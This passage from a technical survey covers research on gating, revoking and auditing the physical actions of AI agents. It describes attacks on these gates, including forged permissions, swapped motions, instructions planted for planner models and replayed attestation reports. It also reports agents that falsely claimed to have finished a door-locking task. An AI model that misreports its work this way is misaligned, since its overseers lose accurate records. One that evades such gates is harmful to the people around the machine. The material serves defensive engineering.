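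Such strict matching can prevent agents from completing tasks. In 400 coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised execution, but the agents completed only 231 safely. In 61 of the others, the agent produced a readable proposal but never obtained authorisation for its effect. The remaining failures came from parsing errors and poor solutions.

### Time of check and time of use

A program may check a fact and then act on it after the fact has changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in agents based on language models. For example, an agent might read a configuration file and then use it after an attacker has swapped it. They combined three defences, one of which fuses the checking tool and the acting tool into a single call. Together, the defences reduced the share of execution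 runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists just two papers on the subject.

Fusing the check with the action works well when the action is almost instant, such as writing to a file. A machine's motion lasts for seconds, so a gate can fuse its check only with the start of the motion. For example, an excavator may receive approval to dump soil at a site, wait briefly with a full bucket, swing for ten seconds and then open the bucket. The operator can close the site at any point. If the closure comes before dispatch, a second check can prevent the motion. After dispatch, something has to keep checking permission while the machine moves and be able to stop it.

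In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks permission both at dispatch and during execution. They tested it on a simulated excavator of about 30 tonnes, with four joint coordinates for the swing of the upper body, the boom, the arm and the bucket.

### The lease on one exact motion

The operator issues a versioned mission, like AuthGuard-R's, and within it a capability that can expire or be revoked. The planner proposes only a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. A trusted program then generates the motion as a schedule of angles for all four joints. A physical checker tests sampled points of this schedule against the limits of the joints, the hydraulic cylinders and the oil flow.

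If both the permission and the physical check succeed, the gateway issues a lease:

*L* = MAC(*n*, *r*, H(*a*), H(𝒯), H(*x*₀), H(*M*), *C*, *B*, *t*₀, *t*ₑ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a tag that only someone with the gateway's secret key can compute. H is a hash. The tag covers a nonce *n*, the request's identity *r*, the action *a*, the generated motion 𝒯, the machine's state at approval *x*₀, the mission version *M*, the capability *C*, the permitted joint drift *B*, and the issue and expiry times. Because the tag covers the motion as well as the action, nobody can attach a different trajectory to the approved label "dump at the site".

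When the time comes to move, the gateway goes through five steps:

1. It verifies the lease's authentication code, expiry time and unused status, and confirms that it controls the channel to the actuators.
2. It compares the hashes of the action, motion, starting snapshot and current mission with those in the lease.
3. It repeats the full permission check under the mission and capability now in force.
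4. It measures the joints and confirms that they have not drifted too far from the start of the motion.
5. It marks the lease as used, opens an execution record and releases the motion to the controller.

The gateway makes the five steps atomic by locking its own records and the revocation records throughout, so no other change can take effect until the steps finish. If the operator closes the site before the steps begin, the gateway refuses the motion. If the closure arrives during the steps, it takes effect after dispatch, and monitoring during execution has to detect it.

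Step 4 reuses the physical check from the time of approval. The state the gateway compares includes only joint angles, so a worker who has walked into the swing area since approval would not invalidate the lease. The drift check also assumes that the excavator's base has not moved.

### How much the machine may drift

A hydraulic arm holding a full bucket sags slightly while it waits, so its joints are never in exactly the same position at dispatch as at approval. A gate that demands an exact match would refuse nearly every legitimate motion. The gateway therefore calculates a tolerance ρ for each motion from the room that remains before a joint or cylinder reaches its limit:

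ρ = max(0, *m* − *v*Δτ/2)

The tolerance is *m* − *v*Δτ/2, where *m* is the smallest margin at any sampled point of the motion, *v* is the highest sampled joint speed and Δτ is the time between samples. For a cylinder, dividing the remaining length by how strongly the length responds to the joints converts it into an angle. The subtracted term allows for movement between samples, because no moment is more than Δτ/2 from the nearest sample and a joint turning at *v* moves *v*Δτ/2 in that time. If *m* is 0.12 radians, *v* is 0.4 radians a second and Δτ is 0.05 seconds, the tolerance is 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11 radians.

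For the motions in the study, ρ was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees. The formula is an approximation because it treats the relation between joints and cylinders as linear near each sample. It also covers only the machine's mechanical limits, not where the soil lands. If the bucket is eight metres from the pivot, a swing error of 0.1 radians shifts it by 0.8 metres.

The researchers compared this approach with a gate that required the state to match exactly. In a test of commands alone, with a fixed tolerance of 10 millimetres at the tool tip, the exact gate rejected 24 legitimate requests because the tip had moved by 4 millimetres. In the simulations with a loaded bucket, all 52 delayed dispatches showed some drift, so exact matching would have blocked them all. The largest drift was 0.0033 radians, far below the tolerance.

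### Results of the dispatch tests

The command test consisted of 552 attacks and 120 legitimate requests. The attacks came from 23 families with 24 variants each, including forged sources, expired permissions, replaced motions and missions changed after approval. The researchers ran the same cases against gates with different checks:

| Checks in the gate | Unauthorised dispatches in 552 attacks |
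|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical limits only | 504 |
| Mission limits and physical limits, repeated at dispatch | 240 |
| Full check at approval, but only the token's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| Full check at both times, with exact state matching | 0 |
| Full method, with drift tolerance | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not produce an unauthorised dispatch under any gate. They either used an authorised but hazardous target or tried to write directly to the actuators, which the exclusive channel blocked. The physical check did not change the number of unauthorised dispatches.

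The gate that checked authority only at approval failed 120 times, across five families of cases: revocation after approval, a changed mission, a changed target and two kinds of changed state. The full method had no failures and accepted all 120 legitimate requests. Its gateway calls took a median of 0.5 milliseconds per case, a negligible delay for a motion that lasts many seconds.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues also ran automated attackers that saw each refusal and the reason for it, then adjusted the next attempt. These attackers succeeded in all 16 campaigns against every gate except the full method and the exact-matching one. All 5,120 attempts against the full method failed, but the attackers only varied templates that the researchers had written, so a new kind of attack could still succeed.

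A simpler gate with mission and physical limits is enough for some threats. When two small Qwen2.5 models planned the work and read planted instructions, it blocked every unauthorised command, as did the full method. The lease adds protection when an approval becomes outdated or someone substitutes another motion. In one loaded simulation, an attacker used the approval for one dumping area to present a motion to a second. The mission permitted both areas, so the simpler gate let the motion through, but the full method found that it did not match the lease.

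Besides the gateway, these results depend on the operator, the permission issuer, the mission store, the motion generator, the physical checker, the sensors, the clock and the executor all working correctly and being out of the attacker's reach. That is a lot to verify, and it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a reference monitor be small. The researchers also assumed that the attacker had no direct access to the actuators, but on a real building site someone with a laptop and a cable might get it.

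### Withdrawing permission during motion

Stopping the planner does not necessarily stop an action it has already started. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six software frameworks for AI agents. Five of them can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, the request paused only its own branch of the program, so a parallel action in the same step went ahead while the person was still deciding. With real language models in control, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Some actions also finished after the framework had reported a timeout.

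Khan's remedy is an external gate that holds each effect until the decision arrives, and it works only if every effect passes through it. Such a gate is enough to stop an unsent email, but a moving excavator has momentum and needs another command to bring it to rest. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for continuous compliance, therefore treats withdrawing authority and physically stopping as separate actions, and choosing how to stop as a separate risk decision.

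In the excavator study, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds of simulated time whether the capability and mission are still valid and whether the joints are within ρ of the planned motion. If any condition fails, the supervisor closes the execution record and requests a stop. To resume, the machine needs a new motion and a new lease.

The stop is a smooth curve for each joint, a polynomial of the fifth degree. Such a polynomial has six coefficients, just enough to match the position, speed and acceleration of the interrupted motion at the start and to reach a chosen position with zero speed and zero acceleration at the end. Before any correction for the load, the end position is

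*u*ₑ = *u* + *Tv*/2 + *T*²*a*/12,

where *u*, *v* and *a* are the joint's position, speed and acceleration at the interruption, and *T* is the duration of the stop. A joint that turns at a steady 0.4 radians a second and stops in two seconds therefore travels another 0.4 radians, or 23 degrees.

The program tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds in 0.05-second steps. It uses the first one at which the joints and cylinders stay clear of their limits and no joint accelerates faster than in the normal motions. If the bucket would end tilted far enough to spill, the program changes the end position so that the bucket curls back to the angle at which it carries soil.

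### What the stop achieved

To test the supervisor, Heydari Shahna and colleagues closed the dumping site at ten moments, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after dispatch, in each of four digging conditions. They compared their stop with three alternatives: no supervision after dispatch, freezing the planned position when the site closed, and a smooth stop without curling the bucket.

| Response to the closure | Most soil in the closed site, closure during dumping | Peak swing torque, closure during the swing | Time to settle, closure during the swing |
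|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 1.23 m³ | – | – |
| Freeze in place | 0.24 m³ | 102% of nominal limit | 6.3 s |
| Smooth stop without curl | 0.51 m³ | – | – |
| Smooth stop with curl | 0.33 m³ | 74% of nominal limit | 2.1 s |

Without supervision, the excavator dumped its whole load in the closed site. With either freezing or the full method, it dumped nothing there if the closure came before the bucket began to open, 11.3 seconds after dispatch. If the closure came later, some soil had already left the bucket, and no command could bring it back. The full method reduced the largest amount dumped there from 1.23 to 0.33 cubic metres.

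Freezing kept more soil in the bucket than the full method, but it strained the machine during the swing. A loaded upper body cannot stop instantly, so it overshot the frozen position and the motor forced it back by as much as 24.9 degrees. The swing drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds. With the smooth stop, the upper body swung back by at most 0.05 degrees.

However, the smooth stop needs more room. Its planned path continued for up to 33 degrees after the interruption, which is an arc of about 4.6 metres for a bucket eight metres from the pivot. That could be dangerous if the operator had closed the site because someone had walked into it. The results favour freezing once the bucket is dumping and the smooth stop while the machine is swinging, but the researchers did not test a controller that switches between them.

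All 96 supervised runs with a closure later resumed under a new authorisation and finished the job. The supervisor caused no unnecessary stops. Across 208 authorised motions, the largest deviation from the plan was 0.070 radians, which was within the tolerance.

### Delay before the stop begins

The simulation left out the delay caused by calculating a stop. The researchers paused the simulated excavator while the program did the calculation, then let it continue along the new path. A real excavator would have kept swinging or dumping during the calculation, which took a median of 142 milliseconds of real time, compared with 0.115 milliseconds for the permission check.

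The pause therefore probably makes the 0.33 cubic metres too favourable. It also hides a timing problem, because the smooth stop starts from the planned state at the moment of detection, and a real machine would have moved on by the time the stop was ready. The program would have to predict where the machine will be or calculate a suitable stop in advance. Freezing a position requires no search for a path, so its results would worsen less in a realistic test.

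The study gives a bound on the total delay. Let *t*ᵣ be the moment when the system records the revocation, Δ the longest interval between two supervision checks, and δ the longest time needed to calculate and install the stop. In the worst case, the revocation arrives just after a check, so the supervisor detects it at *t*ᵣ + Δ. The stop then takes effect no later than

*t*ᵣ + Δ + δ.

A part moving at a constant speed *v* travels at most *v*(Δ + δ) in that time. With checks every 10 milliseconds, an assumed 200 milliseconds to calculate and install the stop, and a speed of 1 metre per second, the part can travel up to 1 × (0.010 + 0.200) = 0.21 metres before it starts braking. The braking distance is additional.

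More frequent checks would hardly help here. Checking every millisecond instead of every ten would save 9 millimetres, whereas halving the calculation time would save 10 centimetres. The median calculation time of 142 milliseconds cannot serve as δ, because the bound must use the longest time and half of all calculations take at least as long as the median.

The bound counts time from when the system records the revocation, so it excludes the operator's reaction time and any delay on the radio link. It also holds only if the program finds a stop that passes its checks, which it did in every test.

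### Revocation on physical robots

*NavGPT-3* (2026) tested a similar form of revocation on a physical Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that a language model and a VLA model steer together. Each permission to move has a version number, and each motion command carries the number that was current when the system issued it. A final filter on the robot passes a command only if its number matches the current one. When the laser scanner detects an obstacle, the system immediately raises the number, which invalidates all waiting commands without any action by the planner. The robot may move again only after fresh sensing and a new permission.

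In the tests, a soft obstacle entered a moving robot's path in 30 trials of each version of the software. When the system handled the obstacle at its next regular control step and the planner and VLA model took turns running, the robot failed to stop in 7 trials, and 95% of the measured stops took no more than 1.84 seconds. With immediate revocation and both models running at the same time, the robot stopped in every trial, and 95% of the measured stops took no more than 0.18 seconds. The researchers counted the robot as stopped only when an independent measurement showed that its speed had stayed below a threshold, not when its software had accepted the stop command.

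Immediate revocation accounted for most of the improvement, reducing the time from 1.84 to 0.42 seconds even when the two models still took turns. In a separate set of 30 trials, the researchers deliberately sent outdated commands again, and the best configuration accepted one in a single trial despite the version numbers. The matching rule should have made this impossible, so the implementation or its timing must have differed from the design.

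Another way to limit outdated commands is to make each one expire quickly. In *AgenticJevNav* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single program controls all motion under a lease of up to 12 seconds, and each motor command lasts only 250 milliseconds. Waiting for a reply over the network never extends the lease. If new commands stop arriving, a robot at the simulated top speed of 0.3 metres per second travels at most 7.5 centimetres before the last one expires, plus its braking distance. On the physical robot, also four-legged, commands could last half a second.

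The same system discards the planner's decision if the goal has changed, if the request is more than eight seconds old, or if the robot has moved more than 0.8 metres or turned more than 35 degrees since the camera image. These limits are much looser than the excavator's, but they apply to short movements that the robot plans from each new image. In one physical trial, the researchers changed the goal from a chair to a suitcase after 22.7 seconds, and the robot turned and reached the suitcase.

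Zhang and colleagues report success in 21 of 30 physical trials. Two of the nine failures were collisions. The researchers had not calibrated the robot's stopping distance or delay. The robot's camera-based obstacle check runs about six times a second and does not measure distance.

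## Receipts and evidence of physical effect

Software can accept a stop command while the robot keeps moving, so NavGPT-3 reports independent measurements of the robot's speed. Similarly, a receipt for a physical action can have a valid signature and still be false, because its accuracy depends on what the signer could observe and whether the signer is reliable.

### Four statements about one action

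Suppose a hospital robot has to put a box of medicine in a cabinet. An investigator may later want to confirm four separate statements about the action, and a different component is best placed to sign each one.

| Statement | Who could sign it | What a dishonest or faulty signer could hide |
|---|---|---|
| The action was permitted | The gate that checked it | The mission did not cover the action |
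| The command was sent | The gate, when it releases the command | The gate sent a different command, or none |
| The controller acknowledged the command | The controller | The arm jammed or never moved |
| The box is in the cabinet | The cabinet's own electronics, as the receiving party, or an independent sensor such as a ceiling camera | The box is missing, or it is the wrong box |

The agent could sign all four statements, since it makes the request and receives the replies. But its signature is the weakest evidence, because an attack or bug that makes the agent misbehave can also make it write a false record.

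None of the statements implies the next, even when every signer is honest. A controller can truthfully acknowledge a command just before the box slips out of the gripper. Later statements don't imply earlier ones either. A box in the cabinet does not prove that the robot had permission to put it there, or even that the robot put it there, since a nurse may have done it. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei system for checking what devices have actually done, therefore distinguishes a condition of the world (the box is in the cabinet) from an event (this attempt put it there). A camera image of the cabinet can establish the condition, but evidence of the event also has to rule out other causes.

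AI agents sometimes report success when the intended effect has not occurred. In one of Huawei's simulations, an agent had to turn off a light, close a door and lock it. In six of the 18 runs without ADF-EA, the door could not close, and the agent declared the task complete in all six. Both language models tested, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 MAX, made this false claim. With ADF-EA, no completed run ended in a false claim. The problem depends on the task. In a separate household simulation, agents without ADF-EA made no false claims of this kind in 30 runs.

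### The fields of a useful receipt

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* requires a signed receipt for every action an agent requests, including those the gate refuses. The specification covers software agents, so the right-hand column below adds what a physical action needs.

| Part of the receipt | What AARM requires | What a physical action also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Tool, operation, parameters and time | A hash of the exact trajectory |
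| Context | Session and accumulated context at the time of the decision | The measured state of the machine and the object at the start |
| Identity | The person, service account and agent, with their privileges | The robot and the controller that executed the motion |
| Decision | The result, the policy that applied and the reason | The mission version and the lease |
| Approval or deferral | Who approved and when, or why the decision had to wait and how it was resolved | Any withdrawal of permission during the motion |
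| Outcome | The execution result and any error | The measured end state, the sensor that measured it and the time by a named clock |
| Signature | A signature that anyone can verify offline | Separate signatures for the command and the measurement |

AARM distinguishes an action's output, the value a tool returns, from its effect, the change in the outside world. The outcome field requires only the execution result, so a gripper program that returns "success" would satisfy it even if the gripper closed without grasping anything. AARM also assumes that its own components are trustworthy, including the one that produces the receipts, but treats the tools as only partly trusted.

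The trajectory hash matters because a receipt that recorded only "dump soil" would have matched either dumping area in the excavator tests. The receipt also needs the start state, since a door that is open after an "open" command may have been open already.

How much weight a measurement deserves depends on which sensor took it and when. For a simulated heating task, Li and colleagues required three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C, taken one second apart and no more than 20 seconds old, from a sensor separate from the heater. A single reading could be taken while the temperature was only passing through that range, and the water could have cooled since an old reading.

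Each robot movement needs at least two receipts with a shared action number, because the gate signs before the movement and the sensor can report only afterwards. Similarly, AARM already issues a second receipt once a deferred decision is final.

### Contracts that specify the evidence

ADF-EA specifies the required evidence in advance, as part of the description of each skill. Li and colleagues call this description a Device Capability Contract and write it as *C* = (*I*, *E*, *V*, *R*). For the skill "open the cabinet", the four parts are:

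- *I*, the invocation conditions: the earlier steps are complete and the target is the right cabinet.
- *E*, the intended effect: the cabinet is open, which the next step requires.
- *V*, the required evidence: a current reading of the state of this particular cabinet.
- *R*, the recovery rules: what the robot may do if the action fails or the evidence does not arrive.

People can compile a contract from manuals, operating procedures and software documentation. The planner uses the contracts to choose its steps, and a separate execution program uses them to decide which steps may run. That program records a device's acknowledgement but never treats it as evidence that the physical effect occurred.

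When the program checks the evidence, the result is "satisfied", "unsatisfied", "insufficient evidence" or "unknown". Only "unsatisfied" means an observation showed that the effect was absent. A missing, outdated or contradictory observation doesn't count as proof of failure.

### A failed, unknown or undone action

The paper's main example is a task with four steps: pick up an object, open a cabinet, put the object inside and close the cabinet. The planner may ask to repeat a step in several situations, and the right response depends on what has happened before.

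| Situation | Example | Permitted next step | What it uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | After the "open" command, a reliable reading shows that the cabinet is still closed | Retry, if the contract allows it | One physical action and one retry |
| Unknown | The robot has carried out the "put" movement, but no evidence shows where the object is | Observe again or stop | One observation, if the robot observes |
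| Success later undone | A reading confirmed that the cabinet was open, but it closed before the robot could put the object in | Open it again as a repair | One physical action, but no retry |
| Still in effect | The cabinet is open and the planner asks to open it again | None, because the repeat has no purpose | Nothing |

After a confirmed failure, a retry does not duplicate anything, because the first attempt had no effect. The contract must still rule out a delayed effect, because a slow motor may open the door a few seconds after the reading, and a second command could then interfere with the first.

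If the outcome of placing an object in a cabinet is unknown, the object may already be there. Repeating the movement may push the robot's empty gripper into the shelf or knock the object over. Observing the cabinet again carries neither risk, and if the object is in place, the robot can close the cabinet without repeating the movement.

If a robot opens a cabinet and someone later closes it, the log should still record the robot's action as a success. The robot needs to reopen the cabinet for its next step. The program allows this only if it has evidence that the earlier opening succeeded, no attempt to open the cabinet is still unresolved, and a current reading shows that the cabinet is closed. An expired reading does not meet the last condition.

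The separate accounts prevent the planner from getting around the limits. Without them, a planner that has used up its retries could describe the next attempt as a repair, or use a different tool with the same effect. ADF-EA counts attempts by their physical effect, so renaming an attempt or revising the plan does not give the planner more attempts.

### When no safe retry exists

Sometimes a robot cannot determine the outcome of an action by observation. Suppose it has to dispense one dose of medicine into an opaque cup, a double dose is forbidden, and the connection fails just after the command. The cup may contain the dose or be empty, and the robot cannot observe anything that would distinguish the two cases.

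Li and colleagues prove that no controller can then guarantee all three of never falsely claiming success, never giving a double dose, and eventually completing the task in both histories. The controller receives the same information in both histories, so it must make the same decision in both. To complete the task when the cup is empty, it must eventually dispense again, which would give a double dose if the cup is full.

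Choosing at random doesn't help either. A controller that is certain to finish when the cup is empty must dispense again with probability one, and it would do the same when the cup is full. This is an old problem in distributed computing, where a program may not know whether a failed remote call took effect.

More information or a better device can solve the problem. A scale under the cup could distinguish the two histories. Alternatively, each command could carry an operation number, and the dispenser could ignore any command whose number it has already processed. If neither is available, the robot has to stop and leave the task unfinished.

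### Tests of ADF-EA

Li and colleagues compared ADF-EA with three other methods in a simulator whose devices have only true-or-false states. ToolGate checks conditions before and after each call, Verified Tool Calls (VTC) checks whether a call has worked before retrying it, and Direct forwards every request. The researchers reimplemented ToolGate and VTC from the published algorithms.

Each method ran once in each of 17 scenarios, which included missing or outdated evidence, a condition that someone had undone, and an attempt to reset the limit on actions. The requests came from a fixed list, so the test involved no language model. The researchers intended methods to complete 14 of the scenarios and used the other three to test whether a method would stop.

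| Result | ADF-EA | ToolGate | VTC | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal and declared completion, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 13 |
| Completed with the required evidence, out of 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Commands that broke the rules, in all 17 conditions | 0 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| Improper repeats, in all 17 conditions | 0 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Stopped safely, out of 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

VTC reached the goal as often as ADF-EA but sent 14 commands it should not have sent. None of the methods blocked a legitimate physical action.

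The comparison favours ADF-EA because its developers chose the conditions and the rules. The published versions of ToolGate and VTC do not limit the number of actions in a whole task or carry an unresolved outcome over to later requests, and ADF-EA's developers did not add these features. In one condition, the task needed three actions but the limit was two. The other three methods broke the limit and reached the goal, whereas ADF-EA kept to it and failed. The results show that the rules work as intended, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

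In the household simulations, a language model chose the steps. In three runs, the researchers closed the container after the robot had opened it. ADF-EA refused the request to put the object in and allowed the robot to reopen the container, and all three tasks succeeded. In three other runs, the robot put the object in but the evidence never arrived. ADF-EA blocked all four attempts to repeat the movement, and each run ended with the object in place, the container open and the task unfinished. Without the evidence, the system could not tell these runs from ones in which the object had fallen on the floor.

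A larger test covered five frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The agents ran 75 household tasks with ADF-EA and 75 without it, all with faults. Agents without ADF-EA received the same rules, but nothing enforced them. Both groups completed all 50 tasks that the rules allowed them to complete. In the other 25, a necessary device became unavailable and the agent was supposed to stop. Every agent eventually stopped, but those without ADF-EA first made 50 calls to unavailable devices. Agents with ADF-EA made no such calls, and ADF-EA blocked none of 197 legitimate requests. ADF-EA therefore improved compliance with the rules but did not raise the completion rate. A call to an unavailable device may not move anything, so ADF-EA did not necessarily prevent 50 accidents.

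The contracts can be wrong too. In a test of six new combinations of existing skills, ADF-EA failed one because its software did not detect that a condition the task had to preserve was already met. The other three methods completed all six.

All the tests were simulations. In the household tests, the simulator reported whether a container was open, whereas a real robot would have to work this out from a camera or a door switch. The researchers prove that ADF-EA claims completion and repeats actions only when justified, but their proofs assume that the evidence it accepts is correct and current.

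### Unknown outcomes after a crash

A computer may crash between sending a command and recording the result. Schrock (2026) proposes rules for this case in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*. The system must record the exact action and its operation number before it sends anything. If it restarts and finds an entry with no final result, it must treat the outcome as indeterminate, even though the command may never have left the computer.

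The proposal defines three outcomes: executed, failed and indeterminate. "Failed" requires positive evidence that the effect did not occur, so a timeout or a lost connection is not enough. An indeterminate action stays closed until an authenticated report from the provider or the system of record resolves it, and the report must match the original action and operation number. Even a confirmed failure does not make the old permission valid again, so another attempt counts as a new action and must pass all the checks.

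These rules suit payments because a bank can look up the transaction in its ledger. If a cabinet has no such record, a sensor or a person has to inspect it. Schrock's draft explicitly does not claim to establish "physical truth". ROSClaw's runtime, a software project that Li and colleagues treat as separate from Cardenas and colleagues' system, handles real machines more cautiously. According to its documentation, it requests an emergency stop after an interrupted action and waits for an operator to review the situation.

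A companion draft, Schrock's *The EMILIA Protocol* (2026), applies the same principle to corrections. If the robot puts the box in the wrong cabinet, moving it back is a new action with its own permission and receipts, and the record of the mistake remains unchanged.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months at most and which the IETF allows to be cited only as work in progress. Version 04 of the first is dated 16 August 2026, so it will expire by February 2027. Version 02 of the second expires on 22 January 2027. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, Inc., and the available tests come from the same team as the software.

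### Receipts signed by the receiving party

The operator of a robot usually controls both the gate and the log, so the robot's owner has to trust the operator's records. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt with a key that neither the agent nor its operator controls. In most of the other receipt schemes he surveyed, the signer is the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs.

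Figuera's protocol, Sello, is for software services, but a medicine cabinet with its own computer could use it as follows:

1. The robot sends its request with a signed authorisation token that contains the owner's public encryption key. Nobody can substitute another key without invalidating the token.
2. The cabinet verifies the token and either carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The cabinet writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the time, and a status of "success", "error" or "denied".
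4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log.

The owner can later find the receipts in the log using a hash of the token. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds, excluding network time, and each signed receipt was 467 bytes.

Someone who stole the cabinet's key could forge receipts and backdate them. Sello therefore uses the time the log accepted a receipt, not the time the signer wrote in it. Once the key's owner reports it stolen, verifiers reject any receipt that the log accepted at or after the official revocation time. Forgeries that entered the log between the theft and that time still pass.

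Receiver-signed receipts would miss much of what a robot does because, as Figuera acknowledges, an agent that contacts no service leaves no receipts. A robot can drive down a corridor or hit a shelf without sending a request to any outside system, so the owner would see only the moments when it used a connected door, lift or cabinet. The receiving party could also collude with the operator, and the log could return only some of the receipts when the owner asks for them. Figuera reported in May 2026 that no service used the protocol.

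The cabinet's reading can be wrong even though the cabinet is independent. If its door switch sticks, its computer will sign "success" while the door is open, even if the computer itself is working properly.

### Tying a record to the machine's software

A signature identifies a key but not the software that used it. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, gives the example of an operator who disables a safety filter. The agent's records would remain complete and correctly signed but would no longer describe the system the owner believes is running.

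Hardware attestation addresses this with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that holds secret keys and a set of registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into a register. It can only extend the register with a new measurement *m*:

*R*ₙₑw = H(*R*ₒₗd ‖ *m*)

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins the two values. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order, so any change to the measured software gives a different result. When a verifier sends a fresh nonce, the chip signs a hash of the registers together with that nonce. The verifier compares the registers with reference values supplied in advance.

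Sokolov added the hash of an action's recorded outcome to one of the registers, so the chip's signature covers both the state of the software and the record. He tested this with Project Veraison, an open-source verifier, which accepted the genuine record and rejected one with a substituted outcome and another with an altered signature.

However, the verifier also accepted an old signed report that Sokolov replayed, because it did not check the report's nonce against the current one. An attacker could have used a report from before the safety filter was disabled to make the machine look unmodified. Sokolov disclosed the flaw and wrote a fix, and the verifier then rejected the replayed report.

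The test conditions were far from those of a working robot. The chip was emulated in software, and the measurements of the firmware, boot loader and operating system were hashes of short labels such as "firmware-v1". None of the measurements covered an AI model. The verifier could detect a substitution only because its reference value already included the hash of the correct outcome, but someone investigating a physical action often does not know the outcome. The Internet-Draft that describes the wider design is an individual submission that no IETF working group has adopted, and version 02 expires on 30 December 2026.

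On a real robot, attestation could help show that approved software produced the record. An investigator could then largely rule out a modified program as the cause of a false entry, but a dirty camera lens could still have caused it. If the approved software misreads an image and wrongly records that the box is in the cabinet, the chip will still sign the hash of that record.

### Several witnesses for one effect

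Requiring evidence from several sources can reduce dependence on a single sensor. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes such a system for actions like prescribing medicine. Each precondition has its own independent authority, which signs a statement about that one fact. The statement includes an expiry time and a random number tied to a single intended action. A central program permits the action only if all required statements are present and valid.

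For the cabinet, a scale in the shelf could sign a record of the change in weight, a camera could sign a record of the label on the box, and a door switch could sign a record that the door is closed. If the box fell on the floor, one of these checks might still pass, but probably not all three. The protection is weaker if the sensors can fail for the same reason, for example if the scale and the camera take their settings from the same incorrect inventory list. Salfeld-Nebgen states that the central program verifies who signed a statement, not whether the statement is true.

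In the same system, the receipt for one action can be a precondition for another. A hospital could require a receipt for placing the medicine box in the cabinet before the robot may lock the cabinet and report the delivery to the ward. This prevents the robot from skipping a step, but if the first receipt is wrong, the robot will lock an empty cabinet and report a delivery, even though every signature is valid.

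## Tamper-evident logs and accident recorders

Signed receipts help an accident investigator only if nobody has since altered, removed or withheld any of them. The robot's operator usually stores them and may have a strong reason to change them after an accident. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect changes but cannot prevent them. Accident recorders address the more basic problem of capturing enough data and keeping it intact through the accident.

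### A hash chain of four entries

Suppose a warehouse robot may drive at up to 100 centimetres per second, and its log records the top speed of each trip. The four entries are 80, 95, 140 and 60, so the robot broke the limit on its third trip. In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint that depends on the entry itself and on the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ)

Here *m*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and H and ‖ again stand for hashing and joining. Real logs mostly use SHA-256, whose results are numbers of up to 78 digits. A toy rule that shows the principle starts from zero, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the speed and keeps the last three digits. For the third trip, 7 × 655 + 140 = 4,725, so the new fingerprint is 725.

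| Trip | Original speed | Original fingerprint | Speed in the forged log | Fingerprint in the forged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 080 | 80 | 080 |
| 2 | 95 | 655 | 95 | 655 |
| 3 | 140 | 725 | 90 | 675 |
| 4 | 60 | 135 | 60 | 785 |

If the operator changes 140 to 90 but doesn't change the fingerprints, an investigator who recalculates the third one gets 675 instead of 725. Deleting the third entry would also be detectable, because the fourth fingerprint would then recalculate to 645 instead of 135.

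However, the operator can recalculate every fingerprint after the change, as in the right-hand columns, which makes the forged log consistent. The operator can also cut off the last two entries, since nothing in the first two shows that more followed. If the robot makes a fifth trip without logging it, the chain contains no trace of the trip.

An outside party that holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can close the first two gaps, but not the one left by the unlogged fifth trip. If an insurer received the value 135 after the fourth trip, it will notice that the forged log ends in 785 and that the shortened log does not contain 135. The copy has to be recent, because a fingerprint sent after the second trip would be 655, which appears in both the altered logs.

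The toy rule is not secure, because a speed of 1,140 would give the same fingerprint as 140. With SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find such a substitute. Signing the entries adds little protection against an operator who also holds the signing key. Kodathala (2026) likewise acknowledges that in *aiAuthZ*, a gateway that authorises AI agents' tool calls, someone with privileged access can rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outside party holds its latest fingerprint.

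### Merkle trees and external anchoring

To check one entry in a hash chain, an investigator must work through the entries around it. A Merkle tree shortens the check. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. With entry hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is H(H(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ H(*c* ‖ *d*)). To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator provides that entry, along with *d* and H(*a* ‖ *b*), and the investigator recalculates the root without seeing the other three entries.

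The proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles. For a log of 10,000 entries, the proof contains 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports this size for a system that logs agents on personal computers. Zhang concedes that a user with full control of the computer can rebuild the whole tree, so an outside party must also hold the root.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a chain, a tree and an outside holder as follows:

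1. The recorder writes each action in a fixed byte format. Besides the usual contents of a receipt, the entry covers the information the agent had read, the software versions and any delegation. It also includes the hash of the previous entry.
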